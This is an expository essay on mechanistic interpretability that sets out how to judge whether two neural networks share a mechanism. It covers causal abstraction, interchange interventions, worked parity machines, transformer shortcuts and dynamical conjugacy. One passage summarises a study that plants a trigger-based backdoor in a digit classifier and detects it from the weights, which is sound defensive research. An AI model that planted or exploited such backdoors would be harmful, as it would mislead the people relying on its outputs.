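# When two neural networks use the same mechanism: equivalence by causal level, resolution and intervention

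## What does it mean to say that two networks share a mechanism?

Training sets a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the units after it, but training produces no explanation of how the network turns inputs into outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain this by finding an algorithm that describes, in terms a person can follow, what happens between input and output. Researchers in this field often want to compare two networks, so they need to know when two networks count as running the same algorithm.

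Two networks can produce the same outputs by different mechanisms. For example, a program can check whether a list of ten whole numbers between 1 and 10 contains each of them exactly once by sorting the list and checking that it reads 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Another program can look for a repeated number, because ten entries without a repeat must include all ten values. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used this contrast to devise six procedures, four that sort and two that count. They hard-coded each one as a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) and generated 100 variants of each, with different weights and architectures but the same procedure. All 600 models reach an accuracy of 96% or more, so nobody could tell from the test scores which ones sort.

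Networks that learn the same task from data can also differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report after each binary digit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 learned the task perfectly. The smallest group of hidden units (the units between input and output) that carries the running answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one. The network with four may still run the same algorithm as the networks with two, since both could track the same single bit but spread it over different numbers of units. Whether their mechanisms differ depends on what one treats as the parts of a mechanism. If people don't state that choice, they can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether two networks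 share a mechanism.

### Where the question comes up

Analysing a large model takes a lot of work. If a small model from the same family shares its mechanism, one analysis serves for both. Sun and Toneva tested this idea on two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, using a task called indirect-object identification. In this task, a sentence introduces two people, say John and Mary, and stops after "John gave a drink to", and the model should supply "Mary". Their score, congruity, is close to 1 when comparing internal activations does not distinguish variants of one model from variants of the other, and close to 0 when it does. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which is consistent with what earlier researchers had found by analysing the models' internals. Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, an analysis of the 160-million-parameter Pythia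 model would also cover the 2.8-billion-parameter one. However, two of the smaller Pythia models, including the 160-million one, also scored unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained a network to read digits from photographs of house numbers, then planted a backdoor by changing the training label to "9" whenever an image carried a small black diamond. Comparing outputs on clean images misses the backdoor because only the diamond triggers it. Their measure, which is computed from the weights, detects it. The measure requires networks built from multiplications in place of the usual activation functions, and it counts two networks as equivalent when their outputs are proportional on every possible input. Two networks that compute the same function in different ways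 would therefore get a perfect score. The measure can reveal a change in what a network computes, even on inputs that nobody thought to test, but it doesn't show how the network computes it.

An auditor often cares most about how a model produces its output. Suppose a model refuses a request. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether the refusal came from an underlying concept of toxicity or from a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Either could produce the same refusals on a test set, but Mueller and colleagues expect a model that relies on the concept to be far more likely to generalise safely to new requests.

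### A network as a causal model

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues observe in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that two descriptions of a trained network are available without any analysis. One lists every weight and is complete but unreadable. The other gives the function from inputs to outputs and leaves out everything in between. A description of a mechanism falls between these in detail, and it usually takes the form of a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from its causes. Because every variable has its own rule, the model also determines what would happen if someone changed one of them. Geiger and colleagues use "mechanism" for a single rule, while Mueller and colleagues report that the literature on causality uses it for a chain from a cause to an effect. Here it means the variables inside a system, together with the rules connecting them, that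 produce a behaviour.

A neural network already fits this format. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes one as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations (the values of a layer's units for that input) and Y is the output. The input determines all the other values. Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs a and b, both positive numbers, a layer of three hidden units, and one output.

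h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = a + b

y = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃) / 2

On the inputs 2 and 5, the hidden units h₁, h₂ and h₃ take the values 0, 3 and 7, and the output is 5. The network always returns the larger input, because h₁ and h₂ add up to the gap between the two inputs, h₃ is their sum, and adding the gap to the sum and then halving the result gives the larger input.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, or replaces its rule, and lets the rest of the system run. Holding h₂ at 0 while the inputs stay at 2 and 5 lowers the output to 3.5. These inputs would never produce that hidden state on their own, so the intervention tests the rule for y where ordinary use does not.

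An interchange intervention replaces values in one run of a network with values from another run of the same network. The hidden units take the values 8, 0 and 10 on the inputs 9 and 1. If we copy the 8 and the 0 into the run on 2 and 5 and leave h₃ at 7, the output becomes 7.5, which is not in either input pair.

That result distinguishes between two programs for finding the larger of two numbers. The first adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the total. If one moves the gap from its run on (9, 1) into its run on (2, 5), it returns (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5, as the network does. The second compares the numbers and picks the larger. If one moves the result of that comparison, "the first is larger", from the run on (9, 1) into the run on (2, 5), the program returns the first number, 2. The two programs agree on every ordinary input, but this swap shows that the network behaves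 like the first program rather than the second.

The comparison relied on a decision about what h₁ and h₂ stand for. An alignment map is a function that records such decisions by assigning values of an algorithm's variables to a network's internal states. For gap-and-sum, the map sends the pair (h₁, h₂) to the number h₁ + h₂. For compare-and-pick, it sends the same pair to a yes or a no, depending on which unit is active. With a map, researchers can run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes a version of this test in which a network and an algorithm count as equivalent if, under at least one map from an allowed family, the algorithm correctly predicts the result of every swap. A larger family makes this condition easier to satisfy, and one network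 may then fit several algorithms.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components claimed to be sufficient for a behaviour. If the maximum network receives only pairs whose first number is larger, h₂ is always zero, so h₁ and h₃ form a circuit that produces every correct answer, but they are not sufficient for the full task. Sun and Toneva therefore define circuits relative to a task. They don't require a circuit to be the smallest possible, because finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable.

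### Level, resolution and rung

The causal level of a description is the choice of variables it treats as causes. In a transformer, the candidates include single neurons, attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text), whole layers, and weighted combinations of many neurons, which Mueller and colleagues call non-basis-aligned directions. Sun and Toneva describe two extremes. In the most detailed description, every neuron is a variable, perhaps a billion of them, and the rules are as simple as multiplication and addition. In the least detailed, there is a single variable whose rule is the entire network. Any two networks with the same function then have the same mechanism, because the description includes no internal parts that could differ.

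Resolution is how finely we distinguish the values of the chosen variables, including how much error we tolerate. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at any red target pecks at a crimson one. It would be misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. Colour is the right variable, but distinguishing between shades of red is too fine a resolution for explaining the peck.

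These two choices correspond to different operations on a causal model. Dropping variables or bundling several into one changes the level, while keeping the variables and merging some of their values changes the resolution. Geiger and colleagues prove that these operations suffice to build any alignment between a detailed model and a simpler one, and they apply all of them to the maximum network. First they drop h₃ and let the output take the sum directly from the inputs. Then they bundle h₁ and h₂ into one variable. Finally they merge all the values of that variable into two, "a is at least as large" and "b is larger", which leaves compare-and-pick. They present it as an abstraction of the original network, meaning a simpler model on which interventions have corresponding effects. The two match on ordinary inputs, but the swap worked out above gives 7.5 in the network and 2 in the simplified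 model, so they don't match under interventions on the bundled variable. Merging the values discards the size of the gap between a and b, which is the only information the output uses from h₁ and h₂.

Judea Pearl, whose work shaped the modern theory of causal inference, sorted causal questions into three rungs by the evidence they require. This distinction is separate from both of the earlier ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate the rungs with refusal. A question on the lowest rung is about observation, such as whether certain activations predict that the model will refuse. A question on the middle rung is about intervention, such as whether changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. A question on the top rung is about a single past case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt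 that a user had tricked it into complying with. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above.

Choosing a rung doesn't determine whether to study single neurons or whole layers, or whether to use fine or coarse resolution. A researcher who has the weights can often answer even top-rung questions by rerunning the same prompt with edited activations. This is harder when the variable is a concept such as harmfulness, because the researcher must know which activations carry the concept before setting it. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims about language models as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

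### The form of a sameness claim

A claim that networks A and B share a mechanism must therefore specify the causal level L, the resolution R and the set of interventions I for which it holds. If any of these is missing, the claim may have no definite truth value.

He and colleagues supply a case in which one index decides. They took five language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained by one recipe and differing only in the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices made in training. All of them solve indirect-object identification almost without error. The level is that of attention heads, of which each model has 144. For the interventions, the researchers took pairs of prompts that call for different names, replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last word of one prompt with their outputs on the other, and counted how often the model then preferred the other name.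 Ask for the smallest set of heads that succeeds more than 90% of the time, and each of the five models needs two. On this measure they are the same. Ask for more than 95%, and some need two heads while others need three. Only the tolerated error has changed, and with it the verdict. (Equal circuit size is a thin kind of sameness in any case, since two models could each use two heads in quite different ways.)

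The intervention set matters as much. The maximum network and compare-and-pick are equivalent when I contains only changes to the inputs, but not once it includes swaps of the hidden pair. Adding interventions to I can distinguish two mechanisms that had looked alike, but it can't make different mechanisms equivalent, because every earlier test still applies. This holds when equivalence requires passing every test; an average score can rise or fall as tests are added. Asiaee illustrates the point about averages with an experiment that swaps a random selection of internal coordinates. A high score means agreement under mild disturbance if each coordinate has a 10% chance of being swapped, and under much more severe disturbance if the chance is 50%. These are different claims, even if a paper calls both "fidelity". We also have to specify which real operations count as which interventions in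 the model. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) connects this to falsifiability, since a non-circular answer may be what allows an experiment to prove a causal model wrong.

### Four tests of sameness

Several fields have studied when two systems are the same, and they sometimes use one term for different notions. In automata theory, which studies abstract machines that move between states as they read symbols, two states of a deterministic machine are equivalent when they accept the same strings. The corresponding notion for labelled transition systems, a more general kind of machine, is bisimulation, in which each state can imitate the other's behaviour. *Decidable Reversible Equivalences for Finite Petri Nets* (2025) gives both definitions. "Dynamical equivalence" has at least two meanings. *Analogous Dynamics of Boolean Network* (2014) uses it for networks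 of on-off units whose models are isomorphic, meaning that a suitable relabelling turns one into the other. Agarwal and Field's *Dynamical Equivalence of Network Architecture for Coupled Dynamical Systems I* applies it to coupled systems with different wiring.

The most settled term, interventional equivalence, comes from the literature on causal models. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) calls two models interventionally equivalent with respect to a chosen set of variables when they give the same distribution over those variables under every intervention that fixes some of them. Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, so equivalent models must have the same observational distribution, but this alone does not make them equivalent. Two interventionally equivalent models can still have different causal graphs.

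No standard text appears to use the four names below as a set, so their definitions here are partly stipulated. Label equivalence holds when the states of two systems can be matched so that, on the inputs considered, matched states have the same labels, such as outputs or decoded variable values. Transition equivalence also requires that matched states lead to matched states when given the same input. Dynamical equivalence holds when a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns one system's update rule into the other's, including in states that normal runs never visit. Interventional equivalence holds when every intervention in the agreed set has a counterpart in the other system with matching effects.

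## What do matching labels and matching transitions show?

Label and transition equivalence are easiest to define for a machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and gives an output after each symbol. Such a machine has a set of states, a start state q₀, an update rule δ that turns the current state and the next symbol into a new state, and an output rule λ that assigns a label to each state. After it has read the symbols x₁ to xₜ, its state and output are

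qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = λ(qₜ)

A recurrent network fits this description, with its vector of hidden activations as the state. On a real computer the number of states is finite, because a model with B bits of memory has at most 2ᴮ configurations (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*).

To compare two machines M and N, we first choose a set of input strings that includes every prefix of each string in it, including the empty string. Then we look for a matching, which is a set R of pairs (q, r), where q is a state of M and r is a state of N. A state may appear in several pairs. M and N are label-equivalent on the chosen strings if some matching R contains the pair of states they reach after each string, and the two states in every pair in R have the same label.

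M and N are transition-equivalent if R also contains the pair (δ_M(q, x), δ_N(r, x)) for every pair (q, r) in R and every symbol x that may come next. The start states match, and each step leads from a matched pair to a matched pair, so by induction the labels agree on strings of any length, including untested strings.

### Four machines for parity

The parity of a bit string is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. XOR takes two bits and gives 1 if they differ. The following four machines all output the parity of the bits read so far.

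Machine A keeps one bit p, which starts at 0, and replaces it with p XOR x whenever it reads a bit x. Machine B stores the whole string and computes the parity only when it gives an output. Machine C has A's bit p and a second bit q. At each step it writes p XOR x into both, but nothing reads q. Machine D keeps all the inputs, adds them up from the beginning at every step, and records whether the total is odd. It keeps the parities from earlier steps, but no later step uses them.

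On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 they go through these states:

| Bit read | A: p | B: stored string | C: (p, q) | D: total, then parity | Output of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1, then 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | (1, 1) | 1, then 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 101 | (0, 0) | 2, then 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1011 | (1, 1) | 3, then 1 | 1 |

The machines give the same output here and on every other string, so they are label-equivalent. They are also transition-equivalent. To match A with B, for example, we pair p = 0 with every string that has an even number of ones and p = 1 with every string that has an odd number. Adding a 1 changes both p and the string's parity, and adding a 0 changes neither.

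The recorded parities of all four machines also satisfy the same equation, pₜ = pₜ₋₁ XOR xₜ. A uses this equation to compute pₜ, whereas in D it holds because the parity of a sum always equals the parity of the sum without its last term, XOR the last term. In D, the earlier inputs affect both pₜ₋₁ and pₜ, but neither parity causes the other. Someone who saw the equation hold in a million runs of D might wrongly conclude that D updates a running bit. Overwriting a recorded parity would reveal the difference, because it would change A's later outputs but not D's.

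Transition equivalence doesn't depend on where a system keeps its state, either. Zubić and colleagues consider a controller that can query an external tool. One of their example tools holds a single bit that it updates exactly as A does. They prove by induction that a controller without the tool can produce the same outputs on every input if its state records the pair (controller state, tool state). The states of the two systems match step by step, even though the parity bit is outside the controller in one and inside it in the other.

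### Decoding a variable and using it

Researchers usually look for a variable such as p with a probe, a classifier trained to predict the variable from a network's activations. In C, a parity probe given only q would be right on every input, although q has no effect on anything. In D, a probe could recover the previous step's parity just as well, although the machine doesn't use that value either.

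B shows a different problem. Its state contains no parity bit, but the stored string determines the parity, so a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to compute it. A linear probe can't do this even for two bits, because it only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, and no weighted sum puts 00 and 11 on one side and 01 and 10 on the other. A probe's success therefore depends partly on what the probe can compute. Using only linear probes reduces this problem but doesn't help with C, where a linear probe reads q perfectly.

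In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) treat probing as evidence that information is present in a network. They use activation patching, a form of interchange intervention, to find out whether the network uses that information.

### What complete agreement already settles

Suppose two machines give the same output after every string. Two states match if the machines reach them after the same string. Matched states have the same label because the outputs agree. If the machines reach a matched pair after the string w, reading one more symbol x takes them to the pair they reach after wx, which also matches. The matching therefore respects transitions. So complete agreement on outputs implies transition equivalence, provided the labels are the outputs.

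A classic result in automata theory, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, explains why. Two strings are equivalent if the machine always gives the same output after both when the same symbols are added to each. For parity, 1 and 1011 are equivalent because both contain an odd number of ones, and there are only two classes, odd and even. The theorem, as stated in *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024), is that a finite machine can recognise a language (a set of strings to accept) exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state for each class, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) explains in connection with extracting automata from recurrent networks. That machine is unique except for the names of its states.

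State minimisation merges all states that no continuation can distinguish, which gives the coarsest resolution that still predicts the outputs. It starts by grouping states with the same output. If some symbol takes two states in one group to different groups, it separates them, and it repeats this step until no group splits. Machines A, B, C and D must all reduce to A, because the classes depend only on outputs and so contain no information about what happens inside. At this resolution, transition equivalence adds no information beyond complete agreement on outputs.

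In principle, a finite number of tests can establish complete agreement. *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) states that two states of an n-state machine that accepts or rejects strings are equivalent if they agree on all strings of up to n − 2 symbols. Treating two machines with m and n states as a single machine gives a bound of m + n − 2. To compare A with another two-state machine, strings of up to two symbols suffice. The bound is much less useful for networks. If each network's entire memory is one 32-bit number, each may have 2³² states, and we would need to test all strings of up to about 8.6 billion symbols.

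### When checking transitions adds something

Researchers compare networks' outputs only on strings of limited length. A version of A that also counts its inputs and always outputs 0 after the hundredth would pass every test on strings of up to 100 bits. Checking its update rules would reveal the fault at the step from 100 to 101. When the rules are simple, checking them also takes much less work than testing runs. A machine with two states and two input symbols has only four cases to check, and if all four are correct, the machine is correct on strings of every length.

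A comparison may also count only the final output for each string. Suppose a modified version of A flips its bit once more at every step, replacing p with p XOR x XOR 1. Over four steps the extra flips cancel, so the modified machine gives the correct final answer on all sixteen four-bit strings. But on 1, 0, 1, 1 its bit takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1, while A's takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1. No fixed matching works at every step, because A's 1 would have to match 0 at the first step and 1 at the second. A matching that alternates between odd and even steps would work, so the criteria for the comparison need to specify whether one is allowed.

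Two systems can produce nearly identical outputs while differing much more in how they work. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that a model which allows exactly the legal next symbols after every valid string has recovered the whole underlying machine. They also show that a nearly perfect model may have recovered very little of it. In their example, players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until every column is full. A model that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column only becomes illegal when it is full.

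Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in trained transformers. They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into turn-by-turn directions and trained models to predict the next turn. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with randomly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The researchers then took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection with the same destination. A model that tracks location should allow the same continuations after both. On a score where 1 is perfect, the models got 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. (A continuation counted as allowed if the model gave each of its turns a probability above 1%, so these numbers depend on that threshold.)

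The difference mattered when drivers had to leave the planned route. At each step, with 10% probability, Vafa and colleagues replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model, which had scored best on the paired routes, did much better.

A finer resolution can also separate machines whose outputs agree completely. If we require a one-to-one matching, so that neither machine makes a distinction the other lacks, A and B fail to match because B enters a different state for every string. A and C still match, since C only ever visits (0, 0) and (1, 1), and B and D match because the string determines every variable in both. This requirement can detect extra memory, but it can't be used to identify which variables have effects.

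### Shortcuts in transformers

Machine D closely resembles what a transformer can do in one layer. A transformer processes all positions in parallel and usually has far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols, so it usually can't devote one layer to each step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) examines how such a network could imitate a step-by-step machine. For parity, it shows that attention can add up the inputs before each position and the rest of the layer can reduce the total to odd or even.

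They also prove that every finite machine has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The construction composes updates instead of tracking states. In parity, a 0 means "keep the bit" and a 1 means "flip it", so the string 1, 0, 1, 1 is flip, keep, flip, flip. The first pair combines to flip and the second to keep. These two results combine to flip, which takes the start state 0 to the final state 1. Each round of pairing halves the number of updates, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines state tracking in general the same way, as composing a sequence of updates drawn from a finite set.

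Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such machines, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. On parity, however, accuracy fell when the share of ones differed from the one half used in training, and fell sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, stayed at 100% in both tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the ones and then convert the count to a parity, but have learned this conversion only for counts that were common in training. A random string of 100 bits almost never contains more than 70 ones, so such counts were rare in training. The explanation fits the pattern of errors, though Liu and colleagues did not fully reverse-engineer the networks.

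### Two algorithms for tracking permutations

Li and colleagues studied which shortcut a trained network uses. In their task, a model receives a sequence of permutations, each a reordering of three or five objects, and must give the arrangement after each one. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each number of objects and kept 10% for analysis. Most experiments started from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. They found two mechanisms that both solve the task well at the training length.

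The associative algorithm composes blocks of permutations. Let the permutations be a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ and the arrangements after each be s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃. One layer computes the products a₀a₁, a₁a₂ and a₂a₃, and the next combines a₀a₁ with a₂a₃ to give s₃. The arrangement s₁ contributes to s₃ because it is the product a₀a₁, but s₂ doesn't, because the network computes it separately in the same layer as s₃. The arrangements still satisfy sₜ = sₜ₋₁aₜ at every step, so a researcher who decoded them and checked this transition rule would find that they follow it perfectly, even though the network doesn't apply it one step at a time.

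The parity-associative algorithm begins with a simpler feature, the parity of the final arrangement. Any permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. The parity of the final arrangement depends only on how many permutations in the sequence are odd, so the network can find it early by counting them. For three objects, knowing the parity narrows six possible arrangements to three. The network then works out the remaining information with an associative procedure.

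Linear probes and attention patterns distinguish the parity-associative models from the associative ones. A linear probe can read the parity of the arrangement from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer or not at all in the associative models. The parity-associative models also have attention heads that focus on odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. On the three-object task, the highest score was 90.1% in a parity-associative model and 3.3% in an associative model.

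Patching provides evidence about which activations a model uses. Li and colleagues changed the first permutation in a sequence, ran the model on the altered version, and restored the original activations at one layer for the first t positions. In the associative models, restoring the start of the sequence stops helping in deeper layers, and the number of positions where it no longer helps grows exponentially with depth, as expected if blocks keep doubling. The parity-associative models show the same pattern when the original and altered sequences produce arrangements of equal parity. When the parities differ, restoring positions after roughly the third to fifth layer gives an answer with the wrong parity, because the model has already computed the parity from the altered input.

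The outputs differ too, if the sequences are long enough. In parity-associative models, accuracy on the full arrangement falls below 98% at a shorter sequence length than accuracy on its parity does. In associative models, both fall below 98% at the same length, and these models usually generalise better. Which mechanism a model learns can depend on the order of the training data alone. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards the associative algorithm and untrained ones towards the parity-associative one, while GPT-2 models split about evenly.

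Li and colleagues describe their signatures as necessary but not sufficient for the algorithms, so a network could show every signature of the associative algorithm and still differ from it in detail. The experiments do rule out some candidates, because the researchers found no evidence of step-by-step tracking. The proportions for different model families have weaker support than the individual case studies, because the researchers sorted those models by how they generalised early in training and didn't repeat the full internal analysis on each one.

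### Proving that a learned controller matches its target

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, used transition equivalence to prove exact agreement. They wrote programs, called experts, that do arithmetic on an unlimited grid, much like a person using squared paper. At each step, an expert reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves or stops. Small recurrent networks learned to imitate these actions without seeing the experts' internal states. For binary addition, the networks trained on 25 recorded runs with numbers of at most three digits. Several networks then passed every test up to the limit of 5,000 digits. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 ones takes more than 50 million consecutive correct actions.

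Even this doesn't establish that a network has learned addition. Papazov and colleagues construct a 14-state controller that matches the 11-state expert on every sum of numbers with up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. They also prove that no algorithm can compute, for any two such controllers, a test length that would be enough to show whether they always agree. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. The bound of m + n − 2 doesn't help here because the grid gives the controllers unlimited memory.

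They therefore extracted a finite state graph from each trained network and compared its rules with the expert's. One method runs the network and groups hidden vectors that lie close together. If vectors in the same group lead to different actions, it halves the distance threshold and starts again. Another method continues training with a penalty that pushes the network's transition probabilities towards 0 or 1, then takes the most probable transition in each case. For binary addition, the extracted controllers have 22 and 17 states.

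The proof divides the expert's work into 27 phases, such as scanning for the plus sign or passing on a carry, and lists the learned states that can occur in each. For every symbol that can appear in a phase, it checks that both controllers write the same symbol, make the same move and enter matching states. This takes 50 checks for the 22-state controller and 52 for the 17-state one. A separate argument shows that every valid sum stays within these phases, and induction extends the result to numbers of any length. Papazov and colleagues give eight such proofs, covering addition and multiplication in binary and decimal and a controller that can simulate any binary Turing machine. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, the researchers verified the arguments, and a program checks the finite lists of transitions.

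The three equivalent controllers still have 22, 17 and 11 states after state minimisation. Minimisation would reduce them to the same machine only if they agreed on every string of symbols, and the grid never supplies most of those strings. For example, if the expert reads a blank in its start state, it stops, whereas the 17-state controller moves left. No valid sum produces this case, so the difference never affects an answer, but minimisation has to preserve it.

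The proof tables also show that the controllers use their states differently. The expert has one state for scanning right along the digits and another for carrying a digit 1 back to the left. The learned 17-state controller uses one state for both the scan and the first step of the carrying, and the symbols it reads next determine which of the two continues. It can therefore get some of the information in the expert's state only from the grid. The two controllers are transition-equivalent on every valid sum, but matching them requires the phase as well as the state.

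These proofs apply to the extracted controllers. Extending them to the networks requires a further assumption, for example that no additional run would ever change the extracted graph. For the 22-state controller, the graph stayed the same from the fourth of 100 sampled runs onward. Papazov and colleagues treat this as evidence for the assumption, not proof.

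## When do two networks have the same dynamics?

Transition equivalence compares two systems only on the states they reach with the chosen inputs. A recurrent network's state is a list of real numbers, and most possible lists never occur in normal use. Noise or a deliberate edit can still put the network into one of these unused states, and what happens next depends on how the update rule acts on that state. Dynamical equivalence compares the update rules on these states too.

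Suppose network M updates its state s to f(s, x) when it receives the input x, and network N updates its state r to g(r, x). M and N are conjugate if there is an invertible map h from M's states to N's states, continuous in both directions, such that

h(f(s, x)) = g(h(s), x)

for every state s and every input x. Running M for one step and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then running N. One map h must work for all inputs. The equation concerns only the update rules, so a claim about outputs must add that s and h(s) give the same output.

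Conjugacy preserves fixed points, which are states that a constant input leaves unchanged. If f(s, x) = s, then g(h(s), x) = h(f(s, x)) = h(s), so h(s) is a fixed point of N. The same argument over n steps shows that h maps cycles of length n to cycles of length n. Conjugacy also preserves stability because h is continuous. If states near s converge to s, their counterparts converge to h(s).

Conjugacy doesn't preserve coordinates, distances or speed. For example, the rules s → s/2 and r → r/8 are conjugate through h(s) = s³, because (s/2)³ = s³/8, but one step of the r rule shrinks its state as much as three steps of the s rule.

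### Two parity systems

The following two systems compute parity. Each has a single real number s as its state and outputs the sign of s, where positive means even.

Linear system: s → (1 − 2x)s

Tanh system: s → (1 − 2x) tanh(2s)

The factor 1 − 2x is 1 when the input bit x is 0 and −1 when x is 1, so each input of 1 flips the sign of the state. We start the linear system at 1 and the tanh system at about 0.96. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the linear system goes through −1, −1, 1, −1, and the tanh system goes through about −0.96, −0.96, 0.96, −0.96. Their outputs agree on every undisturbed run, and they are transition-equivalent, like parity machines A to D.

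The linear and tanh systems are not conjugate on the real line. With x = 0, the linear system leaves every number unchanged. The tanh system leaves s unchanged only if s = tanh(2s), which has three solutions, 0 and about ±0.96. A conjugacy would have to pair infinitely many fixed points one-to-one with three, which no invertible map can do, whether or not it is continuous.

The two systems behave differently once something disturbs the state. If we set the state to 0.5 and then feed in zeros, the linear system stays at 0.5, while the tanh system moves to about 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95. Small disturbances therefore add up in the linear system. If we subtract 0.4 before each of three zeros, its state falls from 1 to −0.2 and its output is wrong. After the same three disturbances, the tanh system's state is about 0.49, which still has the correct sign.

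On undisturbed runs, however, each system visits only two states. On those states, the map that sends 1 to 0.96 and −1 to −0.96 satisfies the conjugacy equation for both inputs. The two systems are conjugate on one set of states but not on another, so anyone claiming dynamical equivalence has to specify which states the claim covers. Even conjugacy on the full domain doesn't guarantee that the systems respond the same way to a change in a single unit, because h may map a change in one unit to changes in many.

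### Finding fixed points in a trained network

A trained network may have hundreds of units, so researchers search for its fixed points numerically. They hold the input constant and measure how far a state moves in one step, for example with

q(s) = ½ ‖f(s, x) − s‖²

which is zero exactly at a fixed point. An optimiser then adjusts the state, leaving the weights alone, until q is close to zero. Researchers usually also keep states that move very slowly compared with the task.

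Next they approximate the rule near each fixed point by a matrix, the Jacobian, which gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every unit one step later. If all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, small errors die out and the fixed point is stable. In the tanh system with x = 0, the Jacobian is a single number, the slope of tanh(2s). The slope is 2 at the fixed point 0, so nearby states move away. At ±0.96 it is about 0.17, so each step removes about five sixths of a small error. In the linear system the slope is 1 everywhere, so errors neither grow nor shrink.

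*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to three tasks, training 2,880 networks for each. The networks differed in architecture, activation function, size, regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and random seed. In the flip-flop task, a network receives three channels that occasionally carry a pulse of +1 or −1, and it must keep outputting the last pulse on each. Networks typically store the eight possible memories as stable fixed points arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points between them direct the state towards the correct corner after a pulse.

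Maheswaranathan and colleagues started each network 100 times near each of its fixed points and recorded where its state went. This gave a graph of the fixed points and the transitions between them. The graphs were very similar across architectures, while a standard comparison of the activations' geometry grouped the networks by architecture. On a task of adding up a noisy signal, some untrained networks were even closer to trained ones, by the geometric measure, than trained networks with different activation functions were to each other.

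These graphs are weaker evidence than a conjugacy. The comparison needed equal numbers of fixed points, so the researchers discarded flip-flop networks with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total. These networks most clearly fail to be conjugate to the rest. The search for fixed points also set the pulses to zero, so it describes what the networks do between pulses. Networks with 64 and 256 units can't be conjugate on their full state spaces, because no continuous map with a continuous inverse exists between spaces of different dimension. Any claim that they share dynamics has to be about a smaller set of states, such as the fixed points and the paths between them.

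### How much solutions vary

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much less uniformity. Their smallest example is a network of two neurons whose state must travel from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in 10 units of time. They trained 10,000 such networks and describe three that solve the task in different ways. One has a stable fixed point near the target, one has a repeating loop near it, and one passes through the target and then decays to zero. The task doesn't distinguish between these networks because it ends at time 10.

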